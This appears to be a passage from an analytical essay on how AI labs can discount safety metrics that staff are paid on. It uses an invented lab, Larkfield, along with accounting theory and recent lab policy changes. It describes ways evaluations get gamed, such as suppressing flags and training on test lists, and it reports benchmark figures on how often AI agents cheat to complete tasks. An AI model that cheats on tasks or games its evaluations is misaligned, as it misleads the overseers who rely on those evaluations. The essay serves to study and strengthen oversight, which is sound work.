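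The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise. thezvi thought it much better to announce the change early than to break the promise quietly before a release. Williams and Freund also preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, although they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The two sides mainly disagreed about how far to trust the company's next promise.

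This case resembles staff pay because the people who judged the models knew which answer would be convenient. At Larkfield a high refusal rate brings a bonus, and at Anthropic a finding of dangerous capability could have brought a pause. Anthropic responded by making less depend on the finding, which amounts to giving it less weight in decisions so that people would judge honestly. The episode gives some support to the theory behind a discount, but also a reason to doubt that a lab would stick to one.

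The two cases also differ in important ways. Nobody has reported that the assessors' bonuses depended on their findings, and a pause would have hurt the whole company. Anthropic had promised to act on a bad result, whereas Larkfield would promise to hold back after a fairly good one. (Breaking either promise means releasing a model the lab had said it would hold.) The evidence about pressure is also limited, since it comes mainly from one insider who had argued for the change for a year. Nobody has yet shown that Anthropic's risk assessments became more accurate after the change.

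Later events gave the defenders of flexibility a better argument. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". In April, thezvi had promised to admit publicly to being wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. It is too early to say whether this pause meets that description, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

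### When a rival is about to release

So far the committee has broken its promise for a respectable reason, to make a more accurate estimate. It might also break the promise because a rival plans to release a model next week and a reading of 98% is reassuring. It may then give the reading more than the best weight in hindsight and accept it without any discount. The table shows what each weight would mean for a model that needs an estimate of 96%.

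| Reading | Promised weight, 0.6 | Best weight in hindsight, 0.75 | Face value, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| 98% | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98% |
| 99% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99% |

For readings between about 97.3% and 98.7%, a committee that wanted only to be accurate would be tempted to break its promise. Between 96% and 97.3%, only a committee that had stopped allowing for gaming would release the model. In both cases, its members would probably say that the evidence was better than they had expected, and they might believe it.

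A rule made in January can protect a lab from this second temptation even if it has no effect on gaming. In January nobody knows which rival will be ahead in December or what the reading will be, so the committee can choose a weight without wanting a particular answer. The weight doesn't have to be lower than the best one in hindsight to give this protection. A promise of 0.75 would also stop the committee from taking a reading at face value, and the committee would have less reason to regret it than a promise of a lower weight.

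At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve risk reports. If the argument that rivals already create much of the risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. thezvi feared that "you should see one of the other guys" would become an excuse for almost any release. Larkfield could similarly let its committee apply the discount but require the board to approve any exception. This would slow down a hurried decision, but it wouldn't help if the directors were just as worried about the rival.

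### What could bind a lab

A lab can't make its promise impossible to break, but it can make a breach slower and easier to see.

| What binds the lab | Who can change it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A written formula | The executives who wrote it | Anyone who knows the reading and the decision |
| A board committee | The board | Directors, if staff show them the readings |
| An outside reviewer | The lab, which hires the reviewer | The reviewer, perhaps months later |
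| Publication | The lab, but in public | Staff, journalists and competitors |
| Law | Legislators | A regulator, if it can get the records |

A formula helps because it leaves little to interpret. Anthropic has clarified or revised its threshold for automated research twice since version 3 came out, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Six-tenths of a gain is much easier to define. People would instead argue about what counts as the reading, so the rule would also have to specify the list of requests and how staff grade the answers.

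Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules for the same reason, and they suggested that new rules for economic policy take effect only after two years. Two years is too long for an AI lab, but Larkfield could apply any new weight only to models whose training starts after the change. Anthropic's policy has no such delay. The company promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could in principle announce a change on the day of a release.

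Without a delay, a lab can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. Its reason, that rushing made the tests worse, was sensible. But a lab can usually find a sensible reason to relax a rule, so someone other than the people bound by it should have to agree to any change.

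At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. The Trust can't veto these changes, though it can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. This is a stronger check than leaving the policy to executives, but directors who share the executives' view of the competition will do little to stop them. Larkfield could give a veto to one or two directors who own no shares, provided they receive the readings directly from the testers.

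An outside reviewer is better suited to enforcing a discount than to judging whether a model is safe, because checking that a committee multiplied the gain by 0.6 takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of AI. Anthropic already commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, about once a year. Such a review can discover a breach but not prevent one, since the model could have been in use for months. Evaluators who work inside the company with employee-level access would notice sooner, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun to work with some. The lab still chooses its reviewers, though, and could replace a strict one unless somebody else has to approve the change.

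Publishing a promise lets people compare it with what the lab did, though the lab can still change its mind. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes the original wording of a goal to find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters could, its target date of 1 January 2027, and a note that the company met it on 6 October 2026. Outsiders have no comparable record of what happened to the security priority in Microsoft's employee reviews. But Anthropic itself decided that it had met its goal, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". Larkfield would need to publish the reading and the decision as well as the rule so that outsiders could check whether it had applied the rule correctly.

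Publicity also has limited power to hold a lab to its promise. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though the promise was public and well known, and took a good deal of criticism for doing so.

Law is the only one of the five that a lab can't change by itself. Williams and Freund note that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab can also keep its more ambitious promises in a different document, and Anthropic has a separate framework for meeting its legal duties. Legislators are unlikely to choose a decision weight for a lab's refusal rate, so a discount would have legal force only if the lab put it in the framework that the law requires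 it to follow.

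## Should good and bad readings be discounted equally?

A discount should usually apply only to good readings, because staff whose bonuses rise with a safety metric have a reason to make the model look safer than it is and no reason to make it look more dangerous. Bad readings are therefore about as believable as they would be without the bonus.

The formula Larkfield has used so far does not account for this difference. With a decision weight of 0.6, a reading of 88%, down from last year's 92%, would give an estimate of 89.6%. The committee would conclude that the model is safer than the reading suggests, even though it suspects that its readings are too high.

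### One unsafe model in five

The difference is easiest to see with a test that either flags a model as dangerous or passes it. Out of 1,000 hypothetical models, 200 are unsafe. Without pressure on staff, the test flags 90% of the unsafe models and mistakenly flags 10% of the safe ones. Staff then come under pressure to deliver passes, and half of all flags disappear before they reach the committee. Perhaps a tester reruns the test until the model passes, or a manager decides that a flagged answer is acceptable.

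| | Honest test | Half of all flags suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Safe models flagged | 80 | 40 |
| **Chance that a flagged model is unsafe** | **69%** | **69%** |
| Unsafe models passed | 20 | 110 |
| Safe models passed | 720 | 760 |
| **Chance that a passed model is unsafe** | **2.7%** | **12.6%** |

The pressure removed the same share of true and false flags, so a flag is as informative as before, but a pass is much less informative. Before any test, each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A pass lowers that chance by 17.3 percentage points without pressure but by only 7.4 with it, or 43% as much. So the right decision weight here is about 0.43 for a pass and 1 for a flag. If the committee applied 0.43 to both, it would treat a flagged model as having a 41% chance of being unsafe when the chance is actually 69%.

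If staff suppress even one flag in ten, the chance that a passed model is unsafe rises from 2.7% to 5.0%.

This argument is about gaming, not noise. Noise pushes readings in both directions, so a lab with a noisy metric should be more cautious about both good and bad readings.

### When an alarm loses value

The result depends on which flags disappear and what staff are paid for. The cases in the table all start from the same 1,000 models and differ in what staff do.

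| What staff do | Chance that a flagged model is unsafe | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 69% | 2.7% |
| Suppress three-quarters of false flags and a quarter of true ones | 87% | 7.7% |
| Suppress a quarter of false flags and three-quarters of true ones | 43% | 17.3% |
| Flag half of the models that would have passed | 30% | 2.7% |

In the second row, staff mostly argue away false alarms, so the remaining flags are stronger evidence of a real problem. In the third row, staff hide the worst problems because those would delay a release the longest. A flag then deserves less weight than before, but the weight a pass deserves falls even more.

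The last row is the most important exception for a lab's rules. If the red team earned a bonus for each model it flagged, it might flag models for trivial faults. The committee should then discount only the flags, because they would lose most of their value while passes kept all of theirs.

The committee still shouldn't ignore bad readings. A flagged model in the last row has a 30% chance of being unsafe, up from the committee's initial 20%. False alarms are also easier to expose than false reassurance. If a tester reports that the model explained how to make a nerve agent, the tester can produce the answer and a colleague can try the same request. Colleagues have no such answer or request to check when a careless test misses something dangerous.

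### What accountants do about good news

Accountants have long been more suspicious of good news than of bad. Basu, an accounting researcher, traces the practice back to medieval estates, where an early fourteenth-century guide told auditors to be "faithful and prudent". Under the modern practice, called accounting conservatism, accountants require stronger proof of a gain than of a loss. A company that will probably lose a lawsuit may have to record the cost before the verdict, but one that will probably win has to wait to record the gain.

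One of the accounting scholar Ross Watts's arguments for conservatism, in 2003, was that it protects lenders and shareholders from managers who have reasons to overstate their results. Later theorists asked when that argument holds. *The Stewardship Demand for Conditional Conservatism*, a conference paper, assumes that managers can suppress private information but can't credibly invent it, much like the staff in the flag example. The more easily they can suppress bad news, the more conservatism a company needs to hold them to account. But conservatism also makes the accounts less useful for making decisions.

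One argument for conservatism comes from *The Demand for Accounting Conservatism for Management Control* (Kwon, Newman and Suh, 2001), which shows that when an employer can impose only limited penalties, the best reporting system for motivating staff is always conservative. A lab's penalties are limited in this way, since it can withhold a bonus but can hardly fine an engineer $50,000 for a bad reading.

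In an invented example, a lab called Larkfield pays a staff member a bonus if the safety reading meets a set threshold. Careful work costs the staff member the equivalent of $3,000 in effort.

| | Lenient bar | Strict bar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearing it with careful work | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of clearing it without | 60% | 10% |
| Smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile | $10,000 | $7,500 |
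| Average cost to the lab per person | $9,000 | $3,750 |

Most careless staff clear the lenient bar anyway, so the lab spends much of that bonus without getting more care in return. If the lab could also fine people for failing, it could recover the extra money and would have less reason to prefer the strict bar. Kwon and colleagues find that when penalties are unlimited, whether the best system leans towards good or bad reports depends on the circumstances.

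Larmande (2016), in *Shareholders' Demand for Conservatism?*, disputes the claim that limited penalties always favour conservatism. If staff dislike risk enough, a more generous system can be better. In the example, half of those who work carefully miss the strict bar through bad luck, and they may want compensation for that risk. Larmande also argues that some manipulation may be acceptable if it lets managers use their judgement and report what they know. A lab that replaced its testers' judgement with a rigid checklist might stop them from making the model look safer than it is, but it might also stop them from describing a danger the checklist left out.

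A second argument is that conservatism reduces manipulation. In *On the Relation between Conservatism in Accounting Standards and Incentives for Earnings Management*, Chen, Hemmer and Zhang (2007) study accounts that investors use to value a company and its current owners use to monitor the manager. The owners want a high share price, so they have a reason to inflate the accounts, but inflated accounts are a worse guide to what the manager did. A standard that deliberately biases earnings downwards can improve the manager's contract, because it narrows the gap between the share prices that follow good and bad reports and so reduces the gain from inflating a report.

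A discount on good readings works the same way if it reduces the benefit of a good reading. *A measurement approach to conservatism and earnings management* (Gao, 2013) also treats conservatism as a safeguard against manipulation that benefits managers at the time but is inefficient overall. In Gao's model, good reports face closer scrutiny. Larkfield could do this directly by requiring a team to show more of its working after a reading of 98% than after one of 93%.

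### When strictness backfires

Strictness can also increase manipulation, because it gives staff more bad results to hide. Caskey and Laux (2013), in *Effects of corporate governance and managerial optimism on accounting conservatism and manipulation*, model a manager who wants to expand a company and a board that will agree only after a good report. A conservative accounting system records inconclusive evidence as bad. Before knowing the result, the manager decides how far to weaken the company's controls, and weakens them more if a bad report is likely.

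Larkfield faces this choice whenever a test is inconclusive. Suppose it tests 1,000 models, 200 of which are unsafe, and the test gives a clear and correct answer for 600 and no answer for the other 400. If inconclusive tests count as passes, 120 models fail. If they count as failures, 520 models fail, so staff have more than four times as much to gain from being able to turn a failure into a pass. The table is based on the assumptions that staff match their effort to this gain and that strong oversight makes manipulation twice as hard for them.

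| Oversight | Inconclusive tests count as | Failures that staff turn into passes | Models that pass | Share of these that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Passes | 10% | 892 | 10.3% |
| Weak | Failures | 43% | 705 | 12.3% |
| Strong | Passes | 5% | 886 | 9.7% |
| Strong | Failures | 22% | 593 | 7.3% |

The strict rule works with strong oversight, but with weak oversight it approves fewer models and a larger share of them are unsafe. This matches Caskey and Laux's predictions that better-governed companies will choose more conservative accounting and, more surprisingly, that they will have more manipulation yet make better decisions. If a lab strengthened its oversight and then adopted the strict rule, manipulated results would rise from 10% to 22% of failures, but its approvals would become more reliable.

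Staff may also respond to strict rules by changing what they manipulate. In *Conditional Conservatism and the Limits to Earnings Management* (2012), García Lara, Garcia Osma and Penalva found that conservative accounting reduced manipulation of the books, but that companies replaced it with "real" earnings management, which means changing the business itself to improve the figures, for example by postponing research. At Larkfield, a team that could no longer persuade graders to mark leniently might train the model on the list instead, which is harder to detect.

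The best-known objection to conservatism concerns false alarms rather than manipulation. Contrary to Watts, Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Accounting Conservatism and the Efficiency of Debt Contracts* that conservatism makes lending contracts less efficient. Lenders can often intervene when a borrower's results fall below an agreed level, and a false alarm from conservative accounts can lead to the closure of a sound project. According to Caskey and Laux, the 2009 model implies that conservatism is valuable only when the lender would abandon the project if it received no further news.

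A lab can use that condition. A new model that is much more capable than the last should stay in the lab unless the evidence is reassuring, so a lab can reasonably demand strong proof of safety. A small update to a model that has run safely for a year is different, because the lab would normally release it and the update may fix a danger. Gigler and colleagues left manipulation out of their model, so they don't show that a lab with a gamed metric should treat good and bad news alike. They do show that false alarms do harm, and that discounting good readings will increase that harm.

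### Harsher or softer than the evidence?

Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, show that when a lab commits to a bar in advance, the right bar can demand either stronger or weaker evidence than the one it would choose after the fact. They call the stricter bar harsh and the more lenient one soft.

Their main example is an employer who tests job candidates, some of them unfit. An unfit candidate will probably clear a very low bar without cheating and miss a very high one even with cheating. Cheating helps most when the bar is in between, so the employer can discourage it by lowering a low bar or raising a high one.

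One of their numerical examples can describe Larkfield. One model in five is unsafe. An unsafe model is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100, whereas a safe model is twice as likely to score 80 as 40. The team behind an unsafe model can spend resources to raise the chance that it scores like a safe one. The best bar for release depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one.

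| Releasing an unsafe model is | Bar without a promise | Best bar to promise | Effect of the promise on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 23 | 20 | 8% less |
| Four times as bad | 50 | 50 | None |
| Six times as bad | 82 | 87 | 25% less |

For a serious danger, then, the lab should commit to a higher bar than it would later want to use. If the danger is at least eight times as bad, no score on this weak test would justify a release, and the lab would need a better test. Where mistakes do little harm and most models are safe, a lower bar is better because it gives teams less reason to cheat on models that would probably have passed anyway.

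All of this reverses if most of the effort comes from teams with safe models. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun compare this case to the qualifying exams of doctoral programmes, where able students gain a lot from studying and weak ones gain little. A safety team might spend weeks documenting why its model is safe, which a team with an unsafe model couldn't imitate. The lab should lower a high bar if even teams with safe models would give up on reaching it, because it would lose that evidence. A lab should therefore find out which teams are working to change the score before it decides to be harsh.

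The theory has had little testing. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun point out that the US Food and Drug Administration approved some drugs it had designated as breakthroughs even though later trials showed limited efficacy. A lenient standard for promising drugs would fit their model, but they leave others to test whether it discouraged manipulation.

They also show that the employer can do even better by giving unfit candidates a reason to admit they are unfit. In their model, the reason is a chance of getting the job without being tested. A lab can't release unsafe models by lottery, but it could let a team that reports a flaw in its own model keep part of its bonus.

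### A fixed cut or an estimated one

Larkfield still has to choose the size of the discount. A fixed cut, such as counting 60% of every gain, is easy to understand and check, but it may have little to do with how much staff game the metric.

The alternative is to estimate the weight from an audit measure, such as a fresh set of 1,000 requests. If the audit confirms four points of a six-point gain, the weight is 0.67, but the typical sampling error of 0.6 points could easily make it 0.57 or 0.77. For a two-point gain, the same error would move the weight by 0.3, so a single audit would be almost useless for estimating it.

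Timing is also a problem. If the lab has already audited this year's model, the committee can use the audited rate and doesn't need to discount the list. If the committee sets the weight after seeing this year's results, it is again choosing the best weight in hindsight. An estimated weight makes most sense when the lab calculates it from several earlier models, fixes it in January, and applies it to models that it can't audit in time.

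This arrangement also gives staff a modest reason to be honest, because if a team games the list this year, its own readings will count for less next year. That won't deter team members who plan to leave by then.

### Why high scores shouldn't trigger the discount

The rule also needs a trigger, but applying the discount only when a gain looks suspiciously large could encourage teams to delay real improvements. Suppose Larkfield counted gains of up to three points in full but only 60% of the whole gain if it was larger. A team that really improved its model by three points would get credit for three, while one that improved it by four would get credit for 2.4. The second team would do better to hold back one point of improvement until the next year. With a million harmful requests a month, delaying that point by a year would mean 120,000 extra harmful answers.

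A similar problem is the ratchet effect, a standard topic in the economics of planned economies, in which people hold back because good results now will bring tougher treatment later. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) examine a central planner who knows less than each factory about what it can produce. If the planner learns from a factory's output and then changes the incentive scheme, the factory has a reason to hide what it can do. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) works out how a firm would weigh a higher reward now against harder targets later.

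The effect can remove most of an incentive. Suppose Larkfield pays a team $100 for each flaw it repairs within a day, above a target, and each year the target moves halfway towards the latest result. Ten extra repairs this year earn $1,000, but they raise next year's target by five, which costs the team $500, and the following year's by 2.5, which costs $250. These losses eventually add up to $1,000, so the team gains nothing. At an interest rate of 10%, the later losses matter a little less, and the ten repairs are worth $167.

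Real people don't always respond this way. In experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects when employers didn't compete with each other, but almost none when they did. Skilled AI staff can usually find another job, so they may have less to fear from a tougher target. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, analysed nine annual surveys of managers and found that companies did raise targets after a good year. Yet the managers found their new targets easier than the old ones, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. This is encouraging for senior managers at companies that keep their word, but it is weaker evidence about testers whose lab has just introduced a rule to discount high scores.

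A trigger based on pay avoids the problem, since no reading can set it off. The lab knows in January whether anyone's bonus, rating or promotion depends on the metric. Staff shares would keep the trigger on permanently, so it is simpler to allow for them in the ordinary weight, which the lab estimates from past audits, and reserve the trigger for rewards explicitly tied to the metric.

### A clause for Larkfield

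Larkfield could write the rule as follows. The 0.8 and 0.6 are placeholders for whatever its own audits support.

The committee discounts good readings more than bad ones. The reading is the percentage of requests on the 1 January list that the model refuses, under the grading guide of the same date. To estimate the refusal rate in real use, the committee multiplies the change in the reading since the last audited model by a decision weight, then adds the result to that model's audited rate. The weight is 1 if the reading has fallen and 0.8 if it has risen. For a rise, the weight is 0.6 instead if the reading affected the bonus, rating or promotion of anyone able to change it at any time since the model's training began. The committee separately considers any answer that could help to cause mass casualties, whatever the average. If a tester earns more for reporting a failure, someone without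 that reward must reproduce it before the committee counts it in full, and the model stays in the lab meanwhile. Each January the lab re-estimates the 0.8 and 0.6 weights from its audits of earlier models. It may move each by at most 0.1, and only for models whose training hasn't begun. For three years, the lab will not raise the bonus threshold above 92% because of a high reading. Only the board may approve an exception, and the lab publishes the reading, the weight and the decision.

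In the first year, a reading of 98% gives the familiar 95.6%, below the bar, while a reading of 90% gives 90%.

A simpler version of the second item would fail in the second year. Suppose this year's model scores 98% on the list, but an audit finds that it refuses only 94% of harmful requests. Next year's model is no safer and also scores 98%. If the committee compared the new reading with the audited rate, it would see a gain of four points, count 60% of it, and arrive at 96.4%. The model would clear the bar because of gaming that the lab had already discovered. Comparing the new reading with the old one gives a gain of zero and an estimate of 94%.

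## Would other safeguards do better than a discount?

Two safeguards would probably keep a safety metric more informative than a discount would. The lab could check the metric against a second measure that doesn't affect anyone's reward, or it could make the pay of the people who do the measuring independent of the result. Other alternatives help in fewer situations, and most of them supplement a discount rather than replace it. A useful comparison has to cover how much information the metric keeps, how much effort staff keep making, and how easily anyone can tell whether the lab is doing what it said it would.

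### Leaving safety out of pay

Larkfield could abolish its safety bonus, which is easy to enforce because staff would notice at once if the bonus came back. The refusal rate would become more reliable, although shares would still give staff a reason to want a reading above 96%.

Removing the safety bonus would leave the lab's other rewards in place, and those can discourage safety work. Suppose Larkfield also pays each engineer $10,000 if the new model ships by December, and an extra week of safety work would lower the chance of meeting that date from 80% to 60%. That week would cost an engineer $2,000 in expected bonus. The old safety bonus would have offset this loss if the work raised the refusal rate by two points, but without it the engineer would not be compensated.

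Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) explain in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that, under Holmström and Milgrom's theory, an employer who wants effort on a task that is hard to measure may need weak incentives on every task, including those that are easy to measure. A lab could therefore drop its safety bonus instead of discounting the metrics, but it should then cut the shipping bonus too. It can't weaken the incentive from shares this way, because their value depends on revenue whatever the bonus plan contains.

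The lab then has to rely mostly on the release bar for balance. The bar stops a team from gaining by shipping a model that fails, but it gives nobody a reason to go beyond 96%. Effort above the bar would depend on promotions and on how much staff care about safety for its own sake. That might be enough at a lab full of people who joined for the mission, but a lab hiring hundreds of people a year shouldn't count on it.

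Abolishing the bonus would remove the reason for Larkfield's stricter weight of 0.6, which applies only when someone's reward depends on the reading. Larkfield would still need the ordinary weight of 0.8 for good readings.

### A measure on which nobody's reward depends

Larkfield could instead keep the bonus and ask people outside both teams to write 1,000 fresh requests, sealed until the model is finished. These would provide an independent check on the refusal rate, as the national test did for Texas schools' scores.

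A fresh list of requests would reduce the committee's error much more than a discount would. In the earlier illustration, the best promised discount reduced the typical error only from 1.13 points to 1.08. A fresh list has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and a committee that used it would typically be off by less than that. This assumes that the fresh requests resemble what real users send, which is the hardest part to get right.

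The committee could then use the audited rate without a discount, though the bonus would still lead staff to waste some effort on the old list. If Larkfield paid staff on the fresh list to prevent this, it would no longer have an audit measure.

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Outside testers can provide some independent data. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA gives 62.8% for an older Google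 model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are harder to game than Larkfield's list. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It also finds attacks through public competitions, where entrants don't know which model they are attacking. The competitions have paid over $1 million in prizes for breaking models, whereas Larkfield's red team loses money when it breaks the model.

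Such a tracker can become a target even if nobody at a lab is paid on it, because customers and journalists can read the rankings. Keeping the questions private stops a lab from training on them, but the lab can still write similar ones and train on those. That might make the model safer in general, or only on questions like the tracker's. Testing a closed model also normally means sending the questions to the developer's servers, so keeping them secret depends partly on the developer's good behaviour. A tracker is most useful to Larkfield's committee while the lab keeps it out of every bonus plan and performance review, and even then it will probably become somewhat less useful each year.

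### Outsiders with desks inside the lab

A finished model can look safe even if something went wrong while the lab was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why tests just before release aren't enough. A lab may already have been using the model internally for months, and much of the risk depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

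Labs have recently started to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and will publish its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

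One of these projects is close to the kind of audit Larkfield needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. The review examines the quality of the lab's metrics rather than a single result, so it could reveal distortion that a fresh set of similar questions would miss.

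These evaluators depend on the labs for access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI with a team of six, and stresses the team's right to explain publicly what limited its work. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was using that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that this might prevent a definite finding. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

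*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is much harsher about the other arrangement. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Staff can't train a model on an outside evaluator's judgement the way they can on a metric, but they can prepare what the evaluator sees, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. Larkfield could address this by stating in its release rule that an outside evaluator's reading, where one exists, replaces the internal one.

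A legal requirement would be harder for a lab to withdraw. Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much these audits reveal will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

The best evidence on that point comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and those plants polluted less.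 The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than emissions, but staff who are paid on safety metrics have the same conflict of interest as the auditors hired by the plants.

### Keeping staff guessing

Students who don't know which chapters an exam will cover have to revise all of them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service tests in 1830, and Bevan and Hood made it about English hospitals. By contrast, the magazine *U.S. News* used to publish the exact weights in its law school rankings. Ederer and colleagues report that schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

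Ederer and colleagues use a model to explain when secrecy about the weights is worth having. An employer wants an engineer to balance two tasks but doesn't know which one the engineer finds easier. If both tasks pay the same known rate, the engineer does only the easier one. Offering a choice of two contracts, each paying more for a different task, doesn't solve this, because engineers choose the contract that pays more for the task they already prefer. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of known formulas of this simple kind can get both types of engineer to work on both tasks.

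One solution researchers have studied is a coin toss. The employer announces two pay formulas in advance, but no one learns which metric will count more until the work is done. An engineer who dislikes risk will then do some of each task as insurance.

Suppose a Larkfield engineer finds one task 25% more tiring than the other, and the coin decides which single metric earns a bonus, at a rate of 9 per unit. If the engineer does some of both, the paper's formulas become

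easier task + 1.25 × harder task = 4

easier task − harder task = 0.223 / (dislike of risk × 9)

| How Larkfield pays | Engineer's dislike of risk | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate of 4 on both metrics | Any | 4.0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Very weak (0.005) | 4.1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Moderate (0.02) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Coin toss | Strong (0.1) | 1.9 | 1.7 |

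The lab has to pay people more to accept the extra risk of the coin toss. A known formula is therefore better if the lab knows which task each person finds harder, if people find both tasks equally hard, if staff don't mind risk enough to change what they do, or if the lab doesn't value balance enough. Secrecy does best when people only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and the metrics are accurate.

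The second condition is a problem for AI labs. An engineer with $1 million of shares won't rearrange a year's work to reduce the risk to a $6,000 bonus, so at Larkfield a coin toss would probably give the result in the second row of the table. It might work better for promotions, where people have more to lose.

Hiding the test questions works even on people who don't mind risk. If the red team's list has 1,000 fixed requests, training the model on 40 that it currently fails will raise the score by four percentage points. If an outsider draws the 1,000 at random from a pool of 10,000, training on the same 40 will raise the expected score by only 0.4 points. The team would have to train on 400 failures to expect a four-point gain, and fixing the underlying weakness might be easier.

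Larkfield can make such a draw easy to check by holding it in front of both teams. A secret formula is harder to trust, because staff may suspect that the lab picks whichever version costs it less. A random draw also works well with a discount, and the discount could be smaller because there would be less gaming to allow for.

### Letting managers judge

A manager can notice things that no metric covers, such as whether a tester tried an imaginative attack that failed. Microsoft relies on this kind of judgement for security. But a manager's opinion can be distorted too. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996) shows this in a model where supervisors like some subordinates more than others.

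The supervisor in the model reports on a worker, and the firm checks the report against its own rougher information and penalises any difference. The supervisor's best choice is then

bias = liking for the worker × effect of the report on pay / penalty for bias

A supervisor who dislikes a worker understates that worker's performance. If Larkfield pays workers $1,000 for each point in their manager's rating, a manager might overrate a favourite by two points, which is worth $2,000. If each point is worth only $500, the same manager will overrate the favourite by one point, which is worth $500. Halving the effect of ratings on pay cuts the value of favouritism by three-quarters.

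A supervisor's favouritism does more damage than an unfair bonus, because the firm also uses the supervisor's reports to assign people to jobs. Prendergast and Topel find that when favouritism is harmful overall, firms should weaken incentives, give a supervisor's report less weight than the evidence justifies after the fact, and give more weight to things a supervisor can't distort, such as seniority. A lab that replaces its metric with a manager's opinion may therefore want to commit in advance to discounting that opinion.

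In one version of the model, where workers don't mind risk, the best policy is to keep the supervisor's report out of pay and use it only to decide who does what. Prendergast and Topel note that a traditional rule of thumb among managers is to keep appraisals separate from merit pay, for much the same reason. Larkfield could likewise use testers' judgements about an AI model in the release decision but never in anyone's bonus.

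Checking up on supervisors can itself distort their reports. Because the firm compares those reports with what it already believes, supervisors try to guess that belief, and so understate good work and overstate poor work. The working-paper version of *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) warns that monitoring can create "yes men". That would be dangerous in a safety team, where the most valuable report is often one senior management doesn't expect.

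In the model, favouritism can also benefit a firm, because supervisors who enjoy having power over others may accept lower pay. That saving is of little use to a lab that needs accurate information about its AI models. Subjective evaluation is also the hardest of the seven safeguards to enforce, because staff have to trust a judgement they can't check.

### Replacing metrics as they wear out

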